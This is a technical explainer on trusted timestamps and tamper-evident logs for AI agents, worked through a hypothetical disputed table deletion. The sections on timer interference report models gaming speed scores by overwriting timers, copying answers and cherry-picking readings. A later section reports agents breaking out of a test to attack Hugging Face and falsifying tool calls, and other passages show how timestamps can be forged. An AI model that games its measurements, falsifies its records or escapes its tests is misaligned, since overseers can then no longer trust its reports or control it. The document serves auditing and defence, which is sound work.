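# Trusted timestamps and freshness checks for the logs of autonomous agents

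## Why an agent's own timestamps are weak evidence

Trusted timestamping establishes when a record was created, in a way that the record's owner cannot change later. People use it for contracts, research data and medical records. The logs of autonomous AI agents now need it too, because an agent may take thousands of actions over hours or days, and someone may have to work out months later what it did and when.

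An *agent* is an AI model that acts through tools, over many steps and with little human review. The model only produces text, some of which requests tool calls, such as a web search or a database command. A separate program, the *harness*, runs the model, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. The *recorder* is the component that writes the log, which in most systems is the harness. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the agent and normally holds its logs. The *verifier* is someone who was not present and must judge the log afterwards, such as an auditor, a court or an unhappy customer. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) take the verifier's position in *Hearsay*. They audited sixteen agent frameworks and report that the harness is the log's only writer in all of them.

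Each record in the log is an *entry*, and its time usually comes from the harness, which reads the clock of the machine it runs on. Anyone with administrator rights on that machine can change the clock, and a program can write a different time into the entry. Sometimes the time comes from the model instead, for instance when an agent's status report includes the hour at which it finished a job. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a prototype of a separate recorder that intercepts tool calls. Such a recorder changes which program writes the entry, but if it runs on the same machine, it still reads the same clock.

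### Entry 4,217

In a hypothetical case, an operator's agent maintains a client's database. Entry 4,217 of the agent's log records the deletion of a table at 14:32:07 UTC. The client withdrew permission to delete at 14:35:00, a time neither side disputes. The operator says the deletion came first, which would mean the agent acted within its authority. If the deletion happened at 14:36, the agent destroyed data it no longer had permission to delete. The missing table doesn't show when it was deleted, and the main evidence is a log held by the operator.

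The case is plausible. In the first scenario Bindschaedler and colleagues list, a coding agent deletes a production database. Investigators must then establish what call ran, which safeguard evaluated it and whether a human approved it.

The timestamp 14:32:07 could mark when the model requested the deletion, when the harness sent the command, when the database finished, or when the recorder wrote the entry. These moments may be milliseconds apart, but if the recorder writes in batches, they may be minutes apart, which is enough to matter here.

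### Hashes, signatures and nonces

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, for example, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a second input with the same result. Someone who holds the hash of entry 4,217 can therefore recognise the genuine entry later without having seen its content. But a hash doesn't show when it was computed, and the operator can compute one for a forged entry as quickly as for a genuine one.

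A signer creates a *digital signature* with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly those bytes, but not when they signed them. If the operator writes "14:32:07" into an entry at midnight and signs it, the signature verifies just as well as one made at that time.

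A *nonce* is an unpredictable value that its issuer uses only once. A verifier picks a long random number, sends it to the operator and asks for a signed reply that contains it. The operator could not have known the number beforehand, so a signed reply containing it must be newer than the request.

### Five questions about an entry

Asking whether a timestamp is "genuine" runs together several questions that need different evidence.

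| Question | Term | What the answer would settle about entry 4,217 |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone change the entry after the recorder wrote it? | integrity | Whether 14:32:07 is the time that the recorder first wrote |
| In what order did the entries come? | order | Whether the deletion stands before or after the entry for the client's notice |
| By when did the entry exist? | latest bound | Whether the entry already existed before 14:35:00 |
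| Before when can the entry not have existed? | earliest bound | Whether somebody made the entry after 14:35:00 and backdated it |
| Is this the current log? | freshness | Whether the operator is presenting an old copy that lacks later entries |

Whether a log's entries are intact and in the right order is largely independent of whether their timestamps are correct. Chaining entries by their hashes is the usual way to show integrity and order, but every timestamp in a chained log can still be an hour wrong.

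The recorder made the entry at some time *t* between the earliest bound *E* and the latest bound *L*, so *E* ≤ *t* ≤ *L*. The permission was withdrawn at *w* = 14:35:00. If *L* falls before *w*, the entry existed while the permission was still in force, which supports the operator's account. If *E* falls after *w*, the recorder made the entry after the withdrawal, and 14:32:07 cannot be the time of writing. The deletion might still have happened before the withdrawal, but the operator then has to explain why a record made after it carries an earlier time. If *w* lies between *E* and *L*, the bounds do not settle the dispute.

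Precision therefore matters as much as strength. Suppose an honest outside party takes a hash of the log every hour, on the hour. For entry 4,217 that gives *L* = 15:00:00, which is 25 minutes too late. To help the operator, the outside commitment has to fall within the 173 seconds between the claimed time and the withdrawal at 14:35:00. If no trace of the entry left the operator's control before then, the operator cannot establish such a latest bound afterwards, even if its account is true.

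### Three adversaries

The *misreporting agent* controls its own words and tool requests. It can put a false time in a report or file, through deceit or ignorance. If the harness stamps entries from a clock that the agent cannot reach, the agent cannot falsify those stamps. An agent that finds a way to tamper with the harness belongs to the next kind of adversary.

The *intruder* controls the harness and the machine under it from a moment that Bindschaedler and colleagues call *t*<sub>c</sub>. After that, they write, the intruder can edit, delete or reorder log entries, or show different versions of the log to different verifiers. An intruder with that much control can also reset the machine's clock. Their system protects the history from before *t*<sub>c</sub>, but they concede that it cannot guarantee the truth of anything written afterward. If somebody broke in at 14:40, a genuine entry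 4,217 already existed, and the verifier needs to know whether anything outside the intruder's control had committed to it by then.

The *dishonest operator* has all the intruder's powers from the first entry, legitimately holds the signing keys, and can take weeks to alter the log. It can regenerate the whole log with times that suit it and sign every line again, and there is no break-in to detect. The client is worried about this adversary because the operator is the party that gains if 14:32:07 is accepted. Ordinary monitoring tools for agents are adequate for an operator who wants to find its own bugs, but they don't account for a dishonest one. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, those tools are built for logs that can be changed and that a single party both writes and reads.

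Computer security researchers often make a similar assumption. *SoK* (2026), a survey of host-based intrusion detection (software that looks for break-ins in a computer's own logs), examined how 38 papers treat trust in the evidence. In 28 of them, the researchers declared the system's core or its stored logs trustworthy, relied on the guarantees of the capture system, or placed the manipulation of evidence out of scope. None of the detectors came with a statement of which conclusions would still hold if someone deleted, delayed or forged records. The assumption is understandable for a detector, which can conclude very little if all its input is suspect, but it is poorly suited to disputes in which the log's keeper is one of the parties.

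### Models that interfered with the timer

The best evidence about misreporting agents comes from tests scored on speed. Typically the agent must write a GPU kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, which is then timed. The agent therefore has an incentive to interfere with the clock, and quite often has some access to it.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes AI models interfering with the measurement of their own run time. It was published by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. In one run, OpenAI's model o3 returned the answer the scorer had already computed and stopped the scorer from measuring the real run time, so its program seemed almost infinitely fast. METR counted reward hacking in 6 of 24 runs of a task called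 "Optimize a Kernel". Its examples were overwriting the timer and copying the scorer's answer, but the count does not separate the two. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether it had acted as the user intended, it acknowledged on many tasks that it had not.

An earlier version of o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs across METR's broad set of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a smaller set of AI research tasks. METR suggests this may be because the model could see the entire scoring function in the research tasks. On rare occasions, METR's paid human testers also gamed the measurement by starting their own clock late.

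The problem has continued into 2026. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel problems, documents agents that hid work from the timer, reused earlier answers during the timed runs, or replaced the timing functions themselves. The evaluation software now checks those functions for tampering. The benchmark also calculates the shortest time in which the hardware could run each program, a limit that agents cannot edit. A measured time below this limit prompts an inspection of both the submission and the calculation. *CANN Bench* (2026) lists tampering with timing among the known risks and requires the evaluator to control the measurement. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a similar check, which rejects submissions that alter timing functions. Its agents also receive written guidance to work honestly, but the researchers do not treat it as enforcement.

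Anthropic reported two episodes in the system card (the document on testing and risks that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In one, a test scored the speed of model training, and Mythos Preview moved the computation to where the timer did not measure it. In the other, a user had asked for faster code, and once the real improvements had run out, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, then recorded an outlier of 7.473 as "NEW BEST". The model had not tampered with the clock, which was presumably right every time, but its choice of which reading to keep was misleading. A recorder could likewise mislead with an accurate clock in entry 4,217 by picking the most convenient of the four candidate moments.

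These cases show that some models will interfere with a time measurement when they can access it and their result depends on it. An agent that expects someone to judge it by its log could be in that position. However, the cases all involved a score, none involved an agent backdating a log entry, and most agents at work have no stake in what time their log shows.

### Models that cannot tell how long they took

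Even an honest agent is bad at judging how long its work takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four language models to estimate how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed the tasks. The median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The median estimates from two smaller open models were too low, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the real times. When asked afterwards how long a finished task had taken, GPT-4o answered 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. In a test closer to real agent work, with six multi-step jobs involving tools, GPT-4o instead underestimated the time, answering 30 seconds for jobs that had run for ten minutes.

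Garikaparthi's explanation depends little on how capable a model is, though six jobs is a small sample and there are newer models than GPT-5. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on a fast processor and 20 on a consumer one, and the model can't tell which from the text it sees. A harness can put the current time into the prompt, but the model has no clock between two such readings.

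*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result. Its experiments on judging the length of dialogues and acting under time pressure indicate that models have some awareness of time passing, which varies with model size and reasoning ability. Both findings can be right, because a model may be able to tell from the length of a conversation that a good while has passed and still be unable to judge short intervals. Entry 4,217 depends on an interval of less than three minutes, and the evidence so far suggests that an agent's own sense of time is useless at that scale.

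### Dating actions after the fact

Some logs don't record when each action happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR then received about 1,300 agent transcripts that gave only approximate start and end times. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they looked for moments when an agent had happened to see a real time, such as the date in a fresh reply from a web server, and spaced the messages between two such moments evenly in time. Often the agents had seen these times only because they had internet access that nobody had intended to give them.

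To test the method, METR hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, nine in ten estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. The test also favoured stretches with many sightings, and METR expects some estimates elsewhere to be wrong by hours. The investigators also could not fully trust the transcripts, because over 7% of them contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. In every detected case, the falsification was a small and obvious experiment.

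An estimate that is off by 12 seconds would be accurate enough to show whether entry 4,217 came before or after 14:35:00, but one that is off by five minutes would not. For a single disputed entry, the verifier may have no way to tell how large the error is.

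## Chaining log entries so that later changes show

An administrator can edit an ordinary log file or database without leaving a trace in it, and most agent tools keep their logs in that form. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reviewed the official documentation of eleven agent-tracing tools as of June 2026 and found none that offers cryptographic evidence of changes to stored records. The usual remedy is a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Haber and Stornetta devised the technique in the early 1990s to timestamp documents.

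### Three linked entries

The table shows entry 4,217 of the database agent's log and the entries before and after it. Entry 4,218 records the client's notice. The four-character hashes are invented; real SHA-256 hashes have 64 hexadecimal characters.

| Entry | Time and content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,216 | 14:31:50, count rows | 3c90 | 8f1a |
| 4,217 | 14:32:07, delete table | 8f1a | b27e |
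| 4,218 | 14:35:00, permission withdrawn | b27e | 05d4 |

The recorder builds the chain as it writes. It hashes entry 4,216 and gets 8f1a. It puts 8f1a into entry 4,217 with the time and the action, then hashes the whole entry to get b27e. It puts b27e into entry 4,218, which hashes to 05d4. The newest hash, here 05d4, is called the *log head*. Because 05d4 depends on b27e, which depends on 8f1a, and so on back to the first entry, the log head commits to everything written so far.

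If the operator later changes the time in entry 4,217 to 14:30:07, the entry's hash changes, say to 61c3, but entry 4,218 still contains b27e, so the two no longer match. If the operator deletes entry 4,217 instead, entry 4,218 comes directly after entry 4,216 and contains b27e where 8f1a should be. Swapping entries 4,217 and 4,218 breaks three links, because those two entries and entry 4,219 each now follow the wrong entry. Entry 4,219, for example, contains 05d4 but follows entry 4,217, whose hash is b27e.

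The operator can repair any of these breaks. After the edit, it writes 61c3 into entry 4,218, which changes that entry's hash, then updates entry 4,219 and each later entry in the same way. For a log of 10,000 short entries, this takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. The repaired chain has no faults, but it ends in a different log head. The change therefore shows only if the verifier has the old head, or another hash from after the altered entry, stored where the operator couldn't reach it. The part of the log written since the last such outside copy is the *compromise window*, where an intruder can rewrite a plain hash chain without being detected.

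An operator can cut off the end of the log without repairing any links. If the operator deletes entry 4,217 and everything after it, the log ends with entry 4,216, and every remaining link is correct. Each entry points backwards, so nothing in entry 4,216 indicates that another entry followed. The shortened log looks just like that of an agent that stopped work at 14:31:50. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that anyone who holds a later entry can detect the cut, but a verifier who has only the shortened log cannot.

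Entries in a chain appear in the order they were written, which may differ from the order of events. An agent can start several tool calls at once, and the recorder has to put them in some sequence. Bindschaedler and colleagues let entries carry a tag for concurrent calls, so that a verifier doesn't assume that an earlier entry caused a later one.

### One fixed way of writing each entry

A hash function works on bytes, while an entry is usually a structured record with named fields. Software can turn the same record into bytes in many ways. JSON, the text format that most agent tools use, doesn't fix the order of the fields, so one program may write the time before the tool name and another after it. A number can appear as 1 or 1.0, and an accented letter can be one Unicode character or two. Each of these differences changes the hash completely without changing the meaning of the record.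 A verifier who loads an unaltered log into a database and exports it again could find every link broken.

The recorder and the verifier therefore need a *canonical serialisation*, a rule that gives every record exactly one sequence of bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues use deterministic CBOR, a compact binary format with fixed rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers. A simpler solution is to store the exact bytes that the recorder hashed and never regenerate them, but this fails if any tool reformats the log.

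The rule must also ensure that two different records never produce the same bytes. If a recorder joins a record's fields with nothing between them, "table 12, row 3" and "table 1, row 23" both become "123", and someone can replace one with the other without changing the hash. Writing the length of each field in front of it removes the ambiguity.

### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry against the head of a chain requires every entry after it. To show that entry 4,217 belongs to a log of 10,000 entries, the operator has to hand over that entry and the 5,783 after it. That is slow, and the later entries may contain other clients' data.

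A *Merkle tree* makes the proof much shorter by hashing entries in pairs. With four entries A, B, C and D, the recorder first hashes each entry, then hashes the results two at a time, and finally hashes the two hashes that remain:

```
              root
            /      \
        h(AB)      h(CD)
        /   \      /   \
     h(A)  h(B)  h(C)  h(D)
```

The root then serves as the log head. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies C and two hashes, h(D) and h(AB). The verifier hashes C, combines the result with h(D) to get h(CD), combines that with h(AB), and compares the result with the root. This *inclusion proof* reveals nothing about A, B or D except the two hashes. It also fixes C's position, because the verifier has to know which hash goes on the left at each step.

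Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold and adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes. For 1,000 entries that is 10 hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256. For 10,000 entries it is 14 hashes, and for a million it is 20.

A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log continues a shorter one without changing it. Suppose the verifier kept the root of the four-entry tree and the operator has since added E and F. The new root is the hash of the old root combined with h(EF), so the operator supplies h(EF) and the verifier computes the hash using the root they kept. If the result matches the new root, A to D are unaltered and in the same places. When the old log doesn't fill a complete subtree, the proof needs more hashes, but its length still grows only with the logarithm of the log's size. Seyedkazemi Ardebili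 credits Crosby and Wallach with efficient trees for both kinds of proof. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that record website certificates, later used such append-only trees across the internet.

A verifier that has kept an old root can thus detect truncation, because no consistency proof can lead from a longer log to a shorter one. The proof does not show that other verifiers received the same root, which is a problem that falls under forked and rolled-back logs.

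If a hash tree is built carelessly, logs of different lengths can have the same root. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype duplicates the last leaf when the number of entries is not a power of two, so the three entries A, B, C produce the same root as the four entries A, B, C, C. The sequence numbers in their entries would expose the copy, but a log without sequence numbers would need to commit to its length separately.

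### Keys that the recorder erases

A plain hash chain contains no secret, so an intruder can recompute it as easily as the recorder can. A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a short tag that the recorder computes from an entry and a secret key, and nobody without the key can compute a valid one. A MAC doesn't help much if the key stays the same, because the recorder needs the key on the machine, and an intruder who takes over the machine gets it too.

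In 1997 Bellare and Yee proposed changing the key as the log grows and destroying the old ones, a property that cryptographers call *forward security*. The recorder starts with a key *K*<sub>0</sub>, and the verifier keeps a copy of it elsewhere. In a version with a new key for every entry, the recorder does the following each time:

1. It computes the tag of entry *e<sub>i</sub>* with the current key: *t<sub>i</sub>* = MAC(*K<sub>i</sub>*, *e<sub>i</sub>*).
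2. It derives the next key with a one-way function: *K*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *F*(*K<sub>i</sub>*).
3. It erases *K<sub>i</sub>*.

Suppose an intruder breaks in at 14:40, just after entry 4,300. The only key on the machine is *K*<sub>4301</sub>. To give an altered entry 4,217 a valid tag, the intruder needs *K*<sub>4217</sub>, and would have to run *F* backwards 84 times to get it. The verifier, who has *K*<sub>0</sub>, can run *F* forwards to compute any key and check every tag. But from entry 4,301 onwards, the intruder can write whatever they like and tag it correctly.

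Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, developed a method for protecting logs on a machine that someone may later capture. It takes little computation, and it prevents the intruder from reading earlier entries or from changing or destroying them undetected. However, it relies on message authentication codes (MACs), and anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, which is a problem if the verifier is a party to the dispute. Holt and Seamons (2005), in *Logcrypt*, used public-key cryptography to let people check the log without being able to write to it.

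Forward security doesn't stop a dishonest operator, because it depends on the recorder erasing each key. An operator who sets up the machine can copy *K*<sub>0</sub> on the first day and retag the whole log a year later. Public verification doesn't prevent this, since the operator still has the initial signing key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes the same weakness in NovaFabric, where whoever keeps the key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it.

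Logs need additional protection against truncation, even when the attacker is an intruder. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that if a system stores its tags in readable form next to the entries, an intruder can easily delete the most recent entries and present an older tag as the current one. An earlier system, QuickLog2, avoids this by keeping a single running tag and overwriting it with each new entry: *T<sub>i</sub>* = *T*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ⊕ MAC(*K<sub>i</sub>*, *e<sub>i</sub>*), where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. An intruder who finds *T*<sub>4300</sub> and wants to end the log at entry 4,216 would have to remove the contributions of 84 entries whose keys no longer exist.

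With a single tag, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not where. Zhao and colleagues' own system, Nitro, therefore also saves the running tag from time to time, encrypted with a mask that it then discards. The verifier looks for the last saved tag that still matches and can rely on the entries up to that point. In tests based on two known attacks, with 20 repetitions and an encrypted tag for every entry, Nitro detected the alteration every time and recovered the unmodified entries correctly.

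An intruder can still wipe the log, and the verifier then learns that evidence is missing but not what it contained. Mishra and Sekar argue in *Sealing the Window* that the main benefit of such schemes is deterrence, because an attacker may rather leave traces that nobody might notice than make an alteration that a check is certain to catch.

### The gap between an event and its commitment

A tag protects an entry only from the moment the recorder computes it. Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues showed in *Logging to the Danger Zone* (2020) that the designers of earlier secure logs had overlooked the time before that. When a program on Linux asks to open a file, for example, the kernel (the core of the operating system) puts a record of the request into a memory buffer. A separate program collects the record and writes it to the log 25 to 250 milliseconds after the event. The researchers broke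 into a machine through one known vulnerability and used another to gain root access (full administrator control). They then removed records of the intrusion from the buffer before the log had secured them, which no cryptography in the log can prevent.

Their defence, KennyLoggings, computes the tag inside the kernel before the record enters the buffer. This adds 340 nanoseconds of kernel work per event, and in their tests it slowed applications that generate many records by 8% to 11%. Mishra and Sekar obtained similar figures at the light loads used in the original experiments. At higher loads, though, KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 made programs 6 to 10 times slower on one processor core, and on eight cores the extra running time reached about 3,000%. Part of this slowdown comes from the standard Linux logger on which both systems build, but most comes from computing the tags one after another.

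Nitro also tags each record immediately, but every processor core has its own key and running tag, so the cores don't wait for each other. Zhao and colleagues report 10 to 25 times less overhead than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times less in everyday applications. They measured QuickLog2's overhead at between 15.9% and 895.1% of the tested program's own processor time. For Nitro, they chose settings from among those that kept the average overhead below 32% in the stress tests. Nitro also lost far fewer records under heavy load, up to about 2%, compared with between 31% and 98% for QuickLog2. Mishra and Sekar note that in the older systems, one dropped record makes it impossible to verify those that follow, so an overload can look like tampering.

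To run fast, Nitro keeps a separate sequence of records for each core. With 36 cores there are 36 sequences, and no cryptographic link shows whether a record from one core came before a record from another. Zhao and colleagues reconstruct the overall order from the timestamps, assuming that the cores' clocks agree or differ by a known amount. The reconstructed order was correct in all their stress tests, but it depends on the machine's own clock, which the order in a single chain would not. A variant called Nitro-R also drops repeated events within a one-second window before tagging. This saves storage but, as they acknowledge, may make the recorded times less precise.

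Nitro still relies on the kernel tagging the records of an attack before the attacker gains root access or reads the keys from kernel memory. A tagged record may then wait about a second before Nitro moves it out of the kernel's buffers, and longer before a copy reaches another machine. During that time an intruder can destroy the record, though not alter it unnoticed.

Mishra and Sekar concentrate on getting records off the machine quickly. They timed the three fastest of 15 recent exploits that give an ordinary user root access, and these shut down the logger 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds after launch. Under heavy load, two common loggers left records exposed for one to ten seconds. Their system, WinSeal, sends records to a remote server after 0.7 to 5 milliseconds, with peaks below 10, and slows programs by 9.5%, or 15% if it also tags the records. A peak close to 10 milliseconds would be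 longer than the fastest exploit. A network interruption would make the delay much longer, which is one reason they recommend tagging as well.

These systems record operating-system events, which can number in the hundreds of thousands per second. An agent's log grows far more slowly, so the median delay of 48 microseconds per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder adds is negligible. A harness can therefore write and tag the entry for a tool call before it sends the call. This is especially valuable when the call is itself the break-in, for example when an agent runs an exploit through a command-line tool. If the harness instead commits entries in batches every few seconds, an exploit that takes 8 milliseconds can remove the record of its own launch. An entry written before the call shows only that the harness was about to send it, so the harness needs to record the result in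 a second entry.

### A log from 2020, written in 2026

None of these methods establishes a log's date. Sahir, who developed Sasana, an open-source tool for auditing AI sessions, demonstrates this in *Your tamper-evident log can still be backdated* (2026). He created a session with three events (a start, a call to a language model and an end) and set the time of each to midnight on 1 January 2020. Sasana's verifier checked the hash chain, structure and completeness, found no errors and reported the log as intact. It did label the session "non-authoritative evidence", because no outside party had vouched for it.

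The verifier had worked correctly, since a chain only shows that nobody has changed the times since the recorder hashed them. A stricter verifier could flag three events in the same microsecond, or a later entry with an earlier time. Such checks catch clock faults and clumsy forgeries, but an operator who invents timestamps can easily make them plausible.

The operator in the database dispute could rebuild its log in this way. The deletion (entry 4,217) would come before the notice (entry 4,218), as the operator claims, but a dishonest operator would put them in that order whatever had happened. The order would be informative if the deletion came after the notice, because that would go against the operator's interest.

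A chain lets a verifier use the date of one entry to limit the possible dates of others. If an outside party can confirm that the log head after entry 4,218 existed by a certain time, then that entry and every entry before it existed by then too. An earliest possible time for one entry also applies to every later entry. If entry 4,000 contains a value that nobody could have known before 14:00, then entry 4,217, whose hash depends on entry 4,000, cannot have been complete before 14:00 either. An operator with thousands of entries therefore needs outside evidence only occasionally, but longer gaps between those occasions make the date of any one entry less precise.

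## Clocks outside the agent's control

Most machines get the time over the network from a *time server*, which gets it from an atomic clock or a satellite receiver. The time passes through several components before it reaches a log entry, and someone can change it at any of them.

| Step | Who can shift the time | How |
|---|---|---|
| Time server | Whoever runs it or breaks into it, or anyone who can fake the satellite signal it relies on | Sending out wrong times |
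| Network | Anyone who controls a router or cable on the path | Altering, delaying or dropping packets |
| Host | The machine's administrator, or an intruder with the same rights | Setting the clock, or choosing a different time server |
| Virtual machine | Whoever runs the host underneath, often a cloud company | Changing the clock that the virtual machine reads, or pausing the machine |
| Recorder | Whoever can change the program or its settings | Writing a different time from the one it read |

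Agents usually have little control over the clock. Many run in containers, isolated environments that share the host's clock and normally cannot set it. But an agent that can edit the recorder's startup settings may be able to falsify the recorder's timestamps without changing the clock. On Linux, for example, the libfaketime library intercepts a program's requests for the time and returns any time the user chooses.

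A dishonest operator controls the host, the recorder, and the choice of time server. Most work on secure time instead assumes that the machine is trustworthy and the network is hostile. That work is still useful here, because an honest operator whose clock is wrong will unknowingly produce a log with wrong timestamps.

### How NTP sets a clock

Computers usually set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF's *Network Time Protocol Version 5* (2025), a draft of the next version, describes a hierarchy of servers. Servers attached to a reference clock form stratum 1, the machines that synchronise with them form stratum 2, and so on. Each reply includes the server's estimate of its own error, which grows with the delays between it and the reference clock.

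A client sends a request at time *t*<sub>1</sub> by its own clock. The server receives the request at *t*<sub>2</sub> and replies at *t*<sub>3</sub>, both by the server's clock, and the client receives the reply at *t*<sub>4</sub> by its own. The client then calculates how far its clock is behind the server's:

θ = ((*t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>) + (*t*<sub>3</sub> − *t*<sub>4</sub>)) / 2

The formula assumes that the request and the reply take the same time to travel. Suppose that both clocks are correct, each packet takes 10 milliseconds and the server replies at once. If *t*<sub>1</sub> is 0, then *t*<sub>2</sub> and *t*<sub>3</sub> are 10, *t*<sub>4</sub> is 20, and θ is zero. If an attacker delays the reply by 200 milliseconds, *t*<sub>4</sub> becomes 220 and θ becomes −100. The client's correct clock now appears to be 100 milliseconds fast, so the client sets it back by that amount.

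Ordinary NTP packets have no signature, so an attacker on the network path can write false times into them. To make a clock four minutes slow, the attacker subtracts four minutes from *t*<sub>2</sub> and *t*<sub>3</sub>. By default, the widely used program ntpd refuses corrections of more than 1,000 seconds, but four minutes is well below that limit.

A client can compare the times from several servers, though an attacker may control more than one. According to the IETF's specification of Khronos, an add-on for NTP clients, the current version of NTP typically relies on a small set of servers, perhaps four. Khronos instead randomly samples from a pool of hundreds, and prevents an attacker from shifting the clock as long as fewer than two thirds of the samples are compromised. But a dishonest operator can run a client without Khronos, or ignore the time it gives.

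### What Network Time Security authenticates

Network Time Security (NTS), defined in the IETF's *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol* (RFC 8915), adds authentication to NTP. The client first connects to a key server over TLS, the encryption that protects websites. The two agree on keys, and the key server sends the client the address of a time server and a supply of cookies, small pieces of data that let the time server recover the keys. The key server then closes the connection and keeps no record of the client. The client includes a cookie in each subsequent time request, and the time server uses the keys to authenticate its replies.

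The client can then verify that a reply came from the intended server and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the server's clock is right. The client also needs the approximate time before it can start, because it has to check whether the key server's certificate has expired.

An NTS reply is also weak evidence for an auditor, because the operator holds the keys that authenticate the reply and could have forged it. A message authentication code in a log has the same weakness.

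NTS also doesn't stop delay attacks. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) explains that NTS authenticates the contents of messages, but an attacker can still change the client's time estimate by delaying them, because the estimate also depends on when they arrive. The paper describes precautions such as querying several randomly chosen servers and rejecting replies with long round trips.

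The Precision Time Protocol (PTP), which industrial and financial networks use when they need more accuracy than NTP provides, has the same problem. According to *PTPsec* (2024), if an attacker delays messages by ε<sub>1</sub> in one direction and ε<sub>2</sub> in the other, the calculated offset is wrong by (ε<sub>1</sub> − ε<sub>2</sub>)/2. It cites one scenario in which the attacker lengthens the optical fibres of an electricity network and another in which the delay grows gradually. Encryption does not protect against a longer cable, because every message arrives unaltered.

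*SoK: State of the time* (2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, reports that delay attacks on PTP can cause errors of several milliseconds, which grow if the attack continues. It considers virtually all clock synchronisation protocols vulnerable to these attacks. But the gap that matters for entry 4,217 is almost three minutes, so an error of a few milliseconds wouldn't matter. To shift an NTP clock by four minutes through delay alone, an attacker would have to hold back packets in one direction for eight minutes, and a client that limits the round trip to a few seconds would reject them.

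An attacker can also drop the packets. According to the survey, the victim then has only its local clock, which gradually drifts from the server's time. A quartz clock that gains or loses 50 microseconds per second would be off by 4.3 seconds after a day and by four minutes after about eight weeks. A sudden loss of contact with the time server is also fairly easy to notice. Network attacks on a well-configured client are therefore a much smaller danger to an agent's log than an administrator who sets the clock by hand.

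### How much error a delay can cause

The client doesn't need to guess how the round-trip time divides between the request and the reply. Suppose it sends a request containing a fresh nonce and receives a signed reply that depends on that nonce. The reply gives the time as *S*, give or take *r*, and the round trip takes *d*.

1. When the server processed the request, the true time was between *S* − *r* and *S* + *r*, provided the server's statement is correct.
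2. The client received the reply after that moment, so the true time on receipt was at least *S* − *r*.
3. The server cannot have processed the request before the client sent it, because the nonce was unpredictable. The processing therefore happened at most *d* before the reply arrived, and the true time on receipt was at most *S* + *r* + *d*.

So when the reply arrives, the true time *T* satisfies *S* − *r* ≤ *T* ≤ *S* + *r* + *d*.

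With *S* = 14:36:10, *r* = 3 seconds and *d* = 0.2 seconds, the true time is between 14:36:07 and 14:36:13.2. If the machine's own clock shows 14:32:07 at that moment, it is between 4 minutes and 4 minutes 6.2 seconds slow. If the agent deleted the table just after the reply arrived, it acted more than a minute after the client withdrew permission, but even an honest recorder using that clock would have logged the deletion at 14:32:07.

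An attacker who delays the reply by a minute extends the interval to 14:37:13.2, but the true time is still inside it. The client measures a round trip of over a minute and can send another request. It can't prove to anyone else that there was an attack, since a slow network could cause the same delay.

The upper limit also depends on the client measuring *d* correctly. If somebody can stop or slow the client's clock while it waits, a ten-minute round trip may look like 0.2 seconds. The lower limit doesn't depend on the client's clock.

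A recorder can keep using one reply for a while by measuring the time since then on its own clock and allowing for drift. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) widens the reply's interval on each side by the largest possible drift per second times the seconds elapsed. If the clock can drift by 50 millionths of a second per second, an hour adds 0.18 seconds to each side. The paper suggests that an NTP client could reject measurements outside the widened interval. The client would then get NTP's precision, and an attacker could shift the clock only within that interval.

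### How Roughtime works

Roughtime is a protocol that supplies signed replies of this kind. It is less precise than NTP, but it produces evidence that people other than the client can check. Ladd and Dansarie describe the following exchange:

1. The client sends a request containing a 32-byte random nonce.
2. The server puts the hashes of several clients' requests into a Merkle tree.
3. The server signs the root of the tree together with a time, the *midpoint*, and a margin of error, the *radius*. The midpoint is the server's time when it processed the requests.
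4. Each client receives the signed statement and an inclusion proof for its own request.
5. The client checks the proof and the signature.

Signing takes far more computation than hashing, so the server uses the tree to answer many requests with one signature. It signs with a temporary key, and a certificate signed with the server's long-term key states when that temporary key is valid. The long-term key can therefore stay off internet-facing machines.

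The radius is at least one second, and Ladd and Dansarie recommend at least three for servers without leap second information. Such a clock is too imprecise for networks that need microseconds, but three seconds is precise enough to show whether the deletion happened at 14:32 or 14:36.

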